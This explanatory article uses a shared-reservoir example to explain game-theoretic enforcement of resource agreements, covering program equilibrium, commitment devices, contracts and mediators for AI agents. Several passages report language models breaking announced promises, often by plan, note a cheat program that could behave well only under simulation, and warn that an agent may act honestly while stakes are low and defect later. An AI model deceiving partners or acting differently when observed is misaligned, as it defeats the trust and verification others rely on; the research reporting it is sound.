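# Enforcing resource-sharing agreements with autonomous agents: commitment, verification and the risk of escalation

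## Sharing a resource when no court can enforce the terms

A resource-sharing agreement sets how much each party may take from something they all depend on, such as a river, a fishing ground, a band of radio spectrum or a cluster of computers. No court can enforce some of these agreements, because the parties are sovereign states, sit in different jurisdictions, or are programs trading amounts too small to sue over. The parties then have to make cheating unprofitable themselves. Autonomous agents (programs that act without a person approving each step) could do much of this by reading the meters, deciding whether somebody took too much, and carrying out penalties. Most of the difficulty predates these agents, though, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes it fairly exactly.

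In a common pool resource, such as a fishery, forest, grazing land, irrigation system or groundwater basin, whatever one user takes is gone for the rest, and shutting users out is hard. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) cites many cases in which users of such resources have made credible commitments without any outside authority. A commitment here is a step that binds a party's later choice, and it is credible when others have reason to expect the party to carry it out. These cases are evidence against an assumption that, according to the paper, is often made in political theory, that people under strong temptation cannot make credible commitments unless an outside agent enforces them.

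### One season at the reservoir

Two operators draw water from the same reservoir each season and have agreed on a quota. If both keep to it, each earns 3. If only one overdraws, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both overdraw, each earns 1. Overdrawing is a breach, which here means either taking more of the shared resource than the agreement allows or failing to do something the agreement requires.

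| First operator's earnings, then second's | Second keeps to quota | Second overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps to quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First overdraws | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second operator keeps to the quota, the first earns 5 by overdrawing and 3 by keeping to it. If the second overdraws, the first earns 1 by overdrawing and 0 by keeping to the quota. The first operator therefore does better by overdrawing whatever the second does, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Both overdraw and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept to the quota.

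This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs: the temptation to breach alone (here 5), the reward for joint restraint (3), the punishment when both breach (1) and the "sucker" payoff for restraint against a breacher (0). Joint breach is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. In 1950, before the story about prisoners was added, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times.

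A promise alone gives the operators no reason to keep to their quotas. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a message that binds nobody and does not itself change anyone's payoff. The message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what it says. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'll be at the second restaurant" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together, but "I will keep to my quota" fails both. An operator whose promise is believed still earns more by overdrawing, and an operator who plans to overdraw has every reason to make the promise. Believing the promise doesn't give the listener a reason to hold back either, since a listener who trusts it earns 5 by breaking the quota and 3 by keeping it.

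Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less than the theory predicts, and that at moderate stakes they often play the prisoner's dilemma as if each wanted to cooperate provided the other did. A promise between two neighbours may therefore have some value, but it has none for an operator who cares only about the numbers in the table.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games, each played only once. In one game, several fishers share a lake and may each take up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds three fish per fisher. Across all the games, the models acted against their publicly announced choice in 56.6% of scenarios. That figure includes generous departures, such as taking fewer fish than announced and so saving the lake. Where a model could profit at the group's expense by breaking its word, it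 did so 38.4% of the time. However, the experimenters assigned the promises, and the prompt told each model to maximize its own payout. With those instructions and no later rounds, the models had little reason to keep their promises.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a seemingly contrary result. Four small open-weight models played ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma with exactly the reservoir's payoffs. In half the runs, the players exchanged one non-binding sentence before each round. Across the four types of game, the messages raised the share of cooperative moves by 18 to 23 percentage points and earnings by 0.4 to 1.0 per round. But without messages, two of the models switched moves almost every round, even in a game where cooperating was better whatever the partner did. The messages may have done more to steady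 erratic players than to make promises credible to calculating ones. The games were also repeated, which changes what a calculating player should do.

### Many seasons

If the operators meet again next season, each can base its actions then on what the other does now. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, the weight a party gives to next season relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, earnings of 3 next season count as 2.7 today, and earnings of 3 the season after that count as 2.43. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next season. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that John Nash pointed out that the two are equivalent in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

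In the same comments Nash described the strategy now called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until it sees a breach and then never cooperates again. At the reservoir, each operator keeps to the quota until one of them overdraws, and both overdraw every season after that. For now, we assume perfect monitoring, meaning that each operator sees exactly how much the other drew.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work out the condition for these same payoffs. Write δ for the discount factor. An operator who keeps to the quota forever earns

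3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An operator who overdraws now gets 5 once and 1 in each season after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

The breach raises the payoff by 2 this season and lowers it by 2 in every later season. With a discount factor of δ, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping to the quota is at least as good as breaching when those losses are worth at least 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold is the gain from breaching divided by the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs, here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Restraint is worth 30 and breach 14 when δ is 0.9, but about 4.3 and 5.4 when δ is 0.3.

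The threshold rises with the temptation. When Jackson and colleagues raise the temptation payoff from 5 to 10 and leave the other payoffs unchanged, the discount factor has to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. A drought that raised the price of extra water would have this effect, so an agreement that held comfortably in wet years could fail in a dry one even if the operators, their patience and the penalty stayed the same.

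Under grim trigger, the wronged operator would carry out its threat, because neither side has to act against its own interest to impose the penalty. After a breach, each side expects the other to overdraw, and against an overdrawing partner restraint earns 0 and overdrawing earns 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this device to the economist James Friedman. After any deviation, the parties fall back on what they would have done in a one-off game.

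The argument requires an agreement with no fixed end date. Suppose the agreement runs for exactly thirty seasons and both sides know it. In the thirtieth, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both overdraw. Restraint in the twenty-ninth therefore can't secure cooperation in the thirtieth, so both overdraw then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Fudenberg and Maskin write that with a fixed final date, the only equilibrium has both players breaching in every period. They add that experiments and anecdote suggest people cooperate in long finite games anyway. One explanation is that each side slightly doubts that the other is so calculating, which gives both a reason to protect their reputations.

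Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides restraint. An operator can always secure 1 per season by overdrawing, whatever the other does. Under the folk theorem, roughly any achievable pattern of average earnings that gives each party more than it can secure alone can be sustained as an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the parties are patient enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of returning to mutual breach is enough to support all of these patterns (Manea, 2016, *Repeated Games*).

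The theorem also allows some unattractive outcomes. Suppose the first operator overdraws every fourth season while the second always keeps to the quota. The first averages 3.5 and the second 2.25, both well above 1, so this arrangement could persist between two patient operators. The operators could also take turns, each drawing the larger amount every other season. Each then averages 2.5, which is worse than the quota, but a grim-trigger threat sustains this arrangement at any discount factor of 0.25 or more, so operators too impatient to keep to the quota might still manage to take turns.

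Permanent overdrawing also remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the other side will overdraw every season regardless, restraint earns 0 and overdrawing earns 1. Patience therefore makes the quota possible but doesn't guarantee it. Talk is more useful here than in the single season. Farrell and Rabin observe that a proposal to adopt trigger strategies is self-committing, since each side's best response to the strategy is the strategy itself. The proposal is still not self-signaling, because an operator who means to cheat would also want the other to agree, in order to earn 5 for one season.

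### What an enforcer has to get right

The calculation assumed a response the other side believes in, a way to detect breaches and a proportionate penalty, all of which real agreements have to supply. These match what resource users do in practice. An earlier version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* reports that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly made credible commitments, monitored one another and imposed sanctions on those who broke their word.

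Grim trigger is a less credible threat if the operators can renegotiate after a breach. Suppose one operator overdraws, earns its 5, then apologizes and proposes to start again. The wronged operator would earn 1 per season forever under grim trigger and 3 per season if it accepted, so it has reason to accept. An operator that foresees this faces no penalty, because it earns 5 this season and 3 in every later season, which beats keeping to the quota at any discount factor. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this objection against threats that hurt the punisher as well as the punished, and they find that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the problem as a longstanding challenge for the theory. One way to avoid it is a penalty that benefits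 the victim. If the breacher has to keep to the quota for a while as the other draws extra, the wronged side earns 5 during the penalty and has no reason to cut it short.

Monitoring is how the parties learn, with more or less error, whether the terms were kept. It can miss a breach, or it can raise a false alarm when everyone complied, as when a faulty gauge reads high. Missed breaches weaken deterrence because the gain of 2 from a breach is certain and the penalty is not. False alarms lead to punishment of parties who complied, and a single one can start a cycle of retaliation. The folk theorem is of limited help with either problem because it concerns what happens as the parties grow more patient, with the quality of monitoring held fixed. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) separately covers how patience, monitoring and payoffs jointly determine the prospects for cooperation,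 which an engineer needs to know when choosing a sensor for a particular reservoir.

The penalty must take away at least what the breach gained, after allowing for delay and the chance that the breach goes unnoticed. Making it more severe than that mostly adds to the losses. Under grim trigger, the operator who did nothing wrong loses 2 per season for as long as the reservoir lasts. With perfect monitoring this doesn't matter, because the penalty is never imposed.

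### Handing the job to a machine

In *Regulation by Software*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann names three ways that software differs from a human enforcer. It is automated, because a program makes its decisions mechanically once it is running. It is immediate, because it can block forbidden conduct, whereas a court would penalize it afterwards. It is also plastic, meaning that a programmer can make it apply almost any rule that can be stated precisely.

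The clearest benefit of using an automated controller at the reservoir is speed. A controller that reads the meters every hour can respond to a breach the same day, so the operator who overdraws benefits for hours instead of a season. If both operators draw through a single valve that shuts at the quota, neither can exceed it. This isn't possible when each operator owns a separate pump, so the controller can then only respond to breaches after they happen.

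A written rule also lets the other side look up the penalty for a breach, whereas they would have to guess at a human partner's resolve. This works only if they can read the rule and check that it is the one running. If the rule stays hidden on its owner's server, they have to trust it as they would a promise. *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a blog post, summarizes Grimmelmann's argument that software can lack transparency and is vulnerable to sudden failure.

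When people enforce a grim trigger, an operator can hope to overdraw once, apologize and negotiate a return to the quota, which weakens the threat. A program with no provision for apologies would carry out the punishment anyway, so the operator would face the full loss and the threat would deter again. This is probably the strongest reason to have a machine enforce the agreement.

A program that can't be talked out of a punishment also does more harm when it is mistaken. Suppose both operators kept to the quota, the discount factor is 0.9, and a gauge misreads. Grim trigger takes each of them from a future worth 30 to one worth 10, over a breach that never happened. Two people would probably inspect the gauge and go back to the quota, but a program that runs the rule as written keeps overdrawing. Its designer could let it accept excuses, but a guilty operator can send the same excuse as an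 innocent one, so the program could then be talked out of punishing a real breach. The owner could also switch the program off once the penalty began to hurt, unless it was built to prevent that. An opponent who expects the owner to switch it off has no more reason to fear the program than to fear the owner.

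## How a program can bind its owner

An owner can gain by making its program impossible to switch off. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a bargainer can do better by giving up some of its options, as long as the other side can see that it has. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, mentions the usual example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel, so that the other driver has to swerve. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, quote Schelling's remark that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice". A conditional commitment depends on what the other party does or has committed to, such as "I will keep to my quota if you keep to yours".

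### Threats that nobody believes

Suppose that for one season the second operator can't overdraw but controls a gate that can cut off water to both operators. It threatens to close the gate if the first operator overdraws. Closing it would leave the first operator with 0 and the second with −1.

```
First operator
 |-- keeps to quota ........................  3, 3
 |-- overdraws; second operator then
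      |-- leaves the gate open .............  5, 0
      |-- closes the gate ..................  0, -1
```

The game can be solved by working backward from the last move. After a breach, the second operator gets 0 by leaving the gate open and −1 by closing it, so it leaves the gate open. The first operator can predict this, so it overdraws and gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get by keeping to the agreement.

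A Nash equilibrium can include this threat. If the first operator keeps to the quota because it expects the gate to close, neither side gains by changing its plan alone, since nobody tests the threat. Game theorists therefore often use a stricter standard, subgame perfection. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as requiring the plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach. The gate threat fails this test, but grim trigger passes because neither side has to act against its own interest to punish.

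Now suppose the second operator connects the gate to a controller that closes it whenever the first operator's meter passes the quota, and gives up any means of overriding the controller until the season ends. The first operator now earns 3 if it keeps to the quota and 0 if it exceeds it, so it keeps to the quota. The second operator also earns 3, instead of the 0 it would have earned if it had kept control of the gate. Its threat to close the gate works because it can no longer choose to leave the gate open after a breach.

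This only works if the first operator knows about the controller. Otherwise, that operator overdraws, the gate closes and both lose. Leskelä notes that the Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger, and then inexplicably told outsiders little about them.

Promises have the same problem as threats. Suppose both operators can overdraw, and the second, which draws its water after the first, promises to do whatever the first did. Once the first has kept to the quota, the second does better by breaking its promise. If the second operator instead publishes a program that copies the first operator's move, it can no longer break the promise, and the first operator chooses between a payoff of 3 for keeping to the quota and 1 for overdrawing.

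Here only one side has to be transparent. When both commit at once, each rule refers to the other, and Bastianello and Ismail show that the rules can then fit more than one outcome, or none. If two people each say "I'll go on vacation if you go", both going and both staying home fit what they said. If one says they'll do the same as the other, and the other says they'll do the opposite, no outcome does. So two operators who each publish "I keep to the quota if you do" still haven't settled whether either will.

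### One season with readable programs

Program equilibrium is one way to avoid this circularity. Each operator submits a program instead of choosing how much to draw. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs either "keep to the quota" or "overdraw". The operators then earn the payoffs listed in the original table for those actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither operator could earn more by submitting a different one.

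The simplest such program keeps to the quota if the other program's text is identical to its own, and overdraws otherwise. If both operators submit it, each earns 3. If one operator submits it and the other submits anything else, it overdraws and the other operator earns at most 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace programs of this kind to McAfee in 1984 and Tennenholtz in 2004.

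Under grim trigger, a breacher gains first and is punished later, so the agreement depends on the operators' patience. Here the other program reads the breacher's code before any water moves, so a breacher can't obtain the temptation payoff of 5. The quota therefore holds even if the game lasts a single season and the operators care nothing for the future, and even in the drought that raised the temptation payoff to 10. But mutual overdrawing remains an equilibrium too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which players choose definite actions is also a program equilibrium.

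Comparing texts is a very brittle test. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that it would fail if one program had an extra space, or said "if the programs differ, overdraw, otherwise keep" instead of "if they are the same, keep, otherwise overdraw". Two operators who both meant to cooperate would then earn 1 each because they wrote the same rule differently. They could agree on an exact text beforehand, but that is hard for complicated programs that different people write at different times.

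### Running the other program

A natural repair is to look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. A program could run the other one and copy its decision, but two such programs would run each other forever. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by keeping to the quota with a small probability ε, without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies that program's decision.

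Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies of the program meet. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain runs to 19 simulations on average. The innermost program keeps to the quota and each program above copies the one it simulates, so both operators keep to the quota every time.

A program that always overdraws meets restraint only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below 3. A subtler cheat would overdraw with some small probability x. It would gain about 2x, because it sometimes earns 5 instead of 3. It would lose about 3(1 − ε)x, because the copying program would overdraw (1 − ε)x more often, usually while the cheat is keeping to the quota. The loss is at least as large as the gain if ε is at most 1/3, and in that range cheating more often doesn't help either.

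The same threshold appears in the repeated game. Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. An operator that overdraws once against tit for tat gains 2 this season and loses 3 the next, so the quota holds if the discount factor is at least 2/3. In Oesterheld's program, the chance of a further simulation, 1 − ε, plays the role of the discount factor, and nested simulations within a single season replace the future seasons that a human agreement would need.

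With three operators, each program has two others to simulate, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the expected number of simulations grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop at the same depth. Simulation can then support essentially the full range of program equilibria, and they prove that some equilibria are impossible to support without the shared sequence. The method also requires that a program can't tell a simulation from the real decision, since otherwise a cheat could keep to its quota in every simulation and exceed it when actually pumping.

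### Proving what the other program will do

The other fix is to have the program search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its counterpart will keep to the quota when dealing with it. If the program finds a proof, it keeps to the quota. Otherwise it overdraws. When two copies of this program meet, both searches seem certain to fail, since neither copy can prove anything until the other has decided.

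They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement that both programs keep to the quota. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and keep to the quota, so P would be true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement. So P has a proof, both programs find it, and both operators keep to the quota. In the interview, Oesterheld adds that the argument still works when the programs examine only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough, and that the two programs' limits can differ.

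As long as its proof system proves only true statements, a program that relies on proofs never keeps to the quota against one that overdraws. A program that relies on simulation occasionally keeps to the quota in that situation. The two kinds of program also cooperate with each other.

The designer has to choose carefully what the program searches for. Suppose it looks for a proof that the other program will *overdraw*, overdraws if it finds one, and otherwise keeps to the quota. By the same logic with the labels swapped, two copies of this program both overdraw, even though the rule sounds more generous because it retaliates only against proven overdrawing.

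Proof also needs code that somebody can reason about. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running it. No method can determine what every program will do, but an operator who wants others to trust its program can write one that is easy to analyse.

Often the parties will see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. With full information this is the game described above, and with no information it is the original prisoner's dilemma. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

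### Which agreement, and on what facts

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that two parties in a game can use conditional commitments to support any outcome they could bring about that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Each such outcome is an equilibrium under some pair of simple commitment devices. The commitments are voluntary, since either party may play the original game without one.

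The theorem doesn't settle which outcome the parties should choose, and a lopsided agreement is as enforceable as a fair one. In the interview, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. If the first operator at the reservoir cooperated 60% of the time and the second always did, the first would earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and the second 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second accepts because the first operator's program would otherwise overdraw every time, leaving the second with 1. The first could keep to the quota as little as a third of the time, which would give it about 4.3 and the second exactly 1. The operators still have to agree on a split, because if each submits a program that enforces its own favourite, the two programs punish each other.

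So far both operators have known all the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers parties that hold private facts. Its example is two countries close to war over territory. The first proposes a split without knowing whether the second's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong second country rejects it and fights. The second country could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also learn its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So it discloses nothing and the war happens, even though both countries could have disclosed everything.

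DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices reveal their owners' private facts only to devices that will do the same in turn and play their part in the agreed outcome. Anyone who submits a device that doesn't meet these conditions learns nothing and faces a punishment. The second country can then show its strength to a counterpart whose device has already ruled out the surprise attack. At the reservoir, an operator could prove that it needs extra water in a drought without letting its neighbour exploit its low reserves.

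With these devices, the parties can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least what it could expect if punished. Earlier commitment devices could support only outcomes in which no party gained by lying about its private facts, a restriction that verified disclosure removes.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a working version from Oesterheld's simulating program. It sometimes cooperates outright to avoid an endless loop, so an agent that cheats can gain a little. They bound that gain at the largest payoff in the game times (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01 and 11% when it is 0.05. An agent that shows its code may also expose its private facts. One proposal is to put copies of both agents in a sealed environment that lets out only their decisions and the facts they agreed to share, and erases everything if a copy tries to send more.

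### Whether the commitment reaches the owner

All these results assume that the submitted program controls how much water its operator takes. But an operator might publish the copy-testing program and run one that always overdraws. It might run the published program on its own pump but have a subsidiary drill a well next to the reservoir. Or it might replace the program after its neighbour has read it.

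Special hardware helps against a false listing. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running inside. They report that this reduces performance by at most 7% on one recent family of graphics chips. They also list attacks on these environments that exploit timing, speculative execution and memory access patterns. The proof covers only the code, so somebody still has to check that the processor controls the pump.

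Leskelä surveys the ways in which AI systems might make commitments credible to one another:

- *Transparent architectures* let agents read each other's decision procedures. Leskelä doubts that systems that grew out of large-scale training will be readable enough, and notes that even the 302-neuron wiring of a nematode worm mostly escapes human understanding.
- *A central arbitrator*, far more capable than the parties, examines each one and reports whether it means what it promises. The parties build it together so that none can secretly bias it, and they have to keep paying for it as they grow more capable themselves.
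- *Trust networks* pass assurances along. If A can't assess C, but B shares components with A and a history with C, then B can vouch for both.
- *Automatic devices* respond to the environment by a simple fixed rule, as the gate controller does.
- *Strategic delegation* sends an agent with different goals from its owner's, such as a manager whose job is to keep the company in a market whatever that does to profits.
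- *Repeated dealings* make a broken commitment costly later.

| Mechanism | The program shown is not the one running | The owner acts through another agent | The owner rewrites the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent architecture | Works if others can inspect the running system | Readable plans may reveal it, but earlier arrangements can stay hidden | Others must read it again before each decision |
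| Central arbitrator | Can inspect the running system | Might infer it from the owner's history | Must keep inspecting |
| Trust network | Depends on what the vouching agent can see | A close neighbour may notice | Old assurances go stale |
| Automatic device | Easy to check if the device is simple | No protection | Strong protection if the owner can't reach it |
| Strategic delegation | The delegate's goals may be hard to verify | No protection | The owner can retrain or dismiss the delegate |
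| Repeated dealings | Matters little, since partners judge conduct | Protects only if partners can trace the conduct | Partners punish the results afterwards |

The hardest failure to prevent is an owner defecting through another agent. Leskelä observes that even with a reliable commitment device, an intelligent owner can arrange its surroundings so that it can still defect. At the reservoir, the practical answer is to have the controller respond to the total draw from the basin, including the neighbouring well. It then matters less which program or company pumped the water, and much of the verification involves measuring water instead of reading code.

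Preventing rewrites also prevents the owner from correcting mistakes in the device. Repeated dealings avoid this problem, but Leskelä warns that an agent planning for the long term may behave honestly while the stakes are low and defect once they are high enough. The mechanisms can partly offset one another's weaknesses, and a simple device backed by the prospect of future seasons looks stronger than either alone.

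Leskelä also argues that elaborate mechanisms favour cooperation over extortion, because a party that wants a deal will go to some trouble to verify a promise, while the target of a threat has good reason not to listen. Simple automatic devices, by contrast, work well for destructive threats but poorly for complicated agreements.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Without binding code, an AI agent's stated intentions are poor evidence of what it will do. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six games of ten rounds each, and in every round they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to. Where deception was most common, more than 90% of these departures were planned. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost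 every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

Readable code gives the other side more evidence of what a program will do, if it can understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names revealed nothing about their behavior, and 84% when the experimenters scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness, which Oesterheld's repair relies on. If two conditional cooperators each misread the other one time in eight, independently, both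 would keep to the quota in only about 77% of seasons. Newer models probably read code better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play two games against each other. One was a prisoner's dilemma with exactly the reservoir's payoffs, and the other was a contest over coins on a grid. In each of ten cycles, the agents wrote programs, had them play ten rounds, and then saw the results and the other side's code. Agents told to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. The programs read the opposing code most in the first cycle and much less after that, as the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Because each program bound its owner for only ten rounds, this looks more like ordinary repeated play than program equilibrium. The experimenters also simulated a population in which more successful types spread. Both cooperative and deceptive agents could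 persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that simply maximized their payoff took over in the coin game.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player can split a sum with another or keep it all. A language model reads the recipient's strategy and then applies the player's own to decide. Of nine strategies, the highest-scoring one shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing came second to last and always taking came last. The payoffs favoured cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. The model also carried out every strategy as written, so the setup excluded the ways an owner could escape its own program.

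Unlike the copy test, plain-language strategies still work when reworded, but Glass notes that the model sometimes misjudges a cooperative strategy and takes from it. Conflict also arose when the model read strategies correctly. One strategy took from anybody who shared with exploiters, including players who shared with everyone. Another took from anybody who would take from players who shared with everyone. Each strategy shared with copies of itself but took from the other.

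## Contracts and mediators for AI agents

Programs that read each other's code can enforce an agreement without a third party, but only if each can interpret the other's code. Contracts and mediators avoid this problem by relying on a trusted executor, which may itself be a program. A contract transfers payoffs between the parties according to what they do. A mediator uses a rule known in advance to act for everyone who delegates to it. In both cases, the operators only have to understand one short rule, but they also have to trust the executor.

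### The smallest transfer that works

Suppose the operators sign a contract under which anyone who overdraws pays the other an amount t. If both overdraw, the payments cancel. An operator whose neighbour keeps to the quota earns 3 by doing the same and 5 − t by overdrawing, so t has to be at least 2. If the neighbour overdraws, keeping to the quota earns t and overdrawing earns 1, so a transfer of 1 would be enough. The smallest transfer that makes keeping to the quota at least as good in both cases is therefore 2, which is what a lone breacher gains. At exactly 2, an operator with a compliant neighbour is indifferent, so the contract should ask for slightly more. With a transfer of 2.5, the payoffs become:

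| First operator's earnings, then second's | Second keeps to quota | Second overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps to quota | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| First overdraws | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Each operator now does better by keeping to the quota, whatever the other does, even in a single season. If both comply, neither pays. Any payment goes to the other operator, whereas grim trigger makes both poorer.

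*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses agreements that only transfer rewards, on the grounds that required actions can be harder to specify or enforce. The reservoir contract needs one number and a meter reading, and doesn't have to specify how either operator runs its pumps.

The transfer can also depend on the current state, such as how full a reservoir is. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies games in which the players' actions change the state and learning agents can agree to binding, state-dependent payments. If every agent sees the full state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. This is a stronger guarantee than the folk theorem gives, because that theorem leaves permanent overdrawing as one of many equilibria.

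The payment for overdrawing still has to be collected, and an operator that breaks its promise not to overdraw may also break its promise to pay. The executor should therefore hold a deposit from each side before the season starts. Deposits matter even more when the parties are AI agents. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that many such agents exist for one task and then disappear, which leaves nobody to penalize later. Their framework stops an agent automatically once it has used up its budget, as a shared valve would at the reservoir.

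### A mediator's rule

A mediator needs control of the pumps instead of a deposit. At the reservoir, its rule could be:

```
Both operators delegate       -> keep to the quota for both
Only one operator delegates   -> overdraw for that operator
Neither operator delegates    -> do nothing
```

An operator that doesn't delegate runs its own pump as before. The first operator's earnings are then:

| First operator's choice | Second delegates | Second keeps to quota on its own | Second overdraws on its own |
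|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Keeps to quota on its own | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Overdraws on its own | 1 | 5 | 1 |

An operator never does worse by delegating than by choosing one of the alternatives, even if its neighbour cheats. If the neighbour delegates too, the operator earns 3 instead of 1 or 0.

The mediator can't control the pump of an operator that doesn't delegate to it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) includes this limit in its definition of a mediator. Each player submits an action and chooses whether to delegate, and the mediator may change only the actions of players who delegate. It can still use those actions to punish the players who don't. In one example, players reserve tables at restaurants with limited space, and a punishing mediator sends everyone who delegated to the same restaurant as the one player who didn't.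 That hurts the holdout, but it also badly hurts the others. The reservoir rule would have a similar weakness if it required all of a hundred operators to delegate, because a single holdout would make the mediator overdraw for the other ninety-nine.

A mediator also has to leave each party better off than it would be acting on its own. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with learning agents in a lopsided prisoner's dilemma, where one player could sacrifice its own payoff. When a naive mediator sacrificed that player whenever both delegated, the agents ended up defecting, as they did with no mediator. When the mediator had to respect each agent's incentive to take part, both agents almost always delegated, even though the mediator's policy didn't maximize their combined payoff.

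### Testing the mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that need no executor of this kind: repetition, in which the same players meet again, and reputation, in which players change partners every round but see what their new partner did before. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on and off. The experimenters told each model to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

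The models played four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. One was a prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices, and each wants to set the slightly lower one. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players contribute to a pot that is increased by half and split evenly among them, regardless of who contributed.

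Each model wrote and proposed a contract or a mediator's rule. The models then voted and played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. This requirement matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, earlier theoretical work showed that side payments each player promises unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The average payoffs below are scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

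| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

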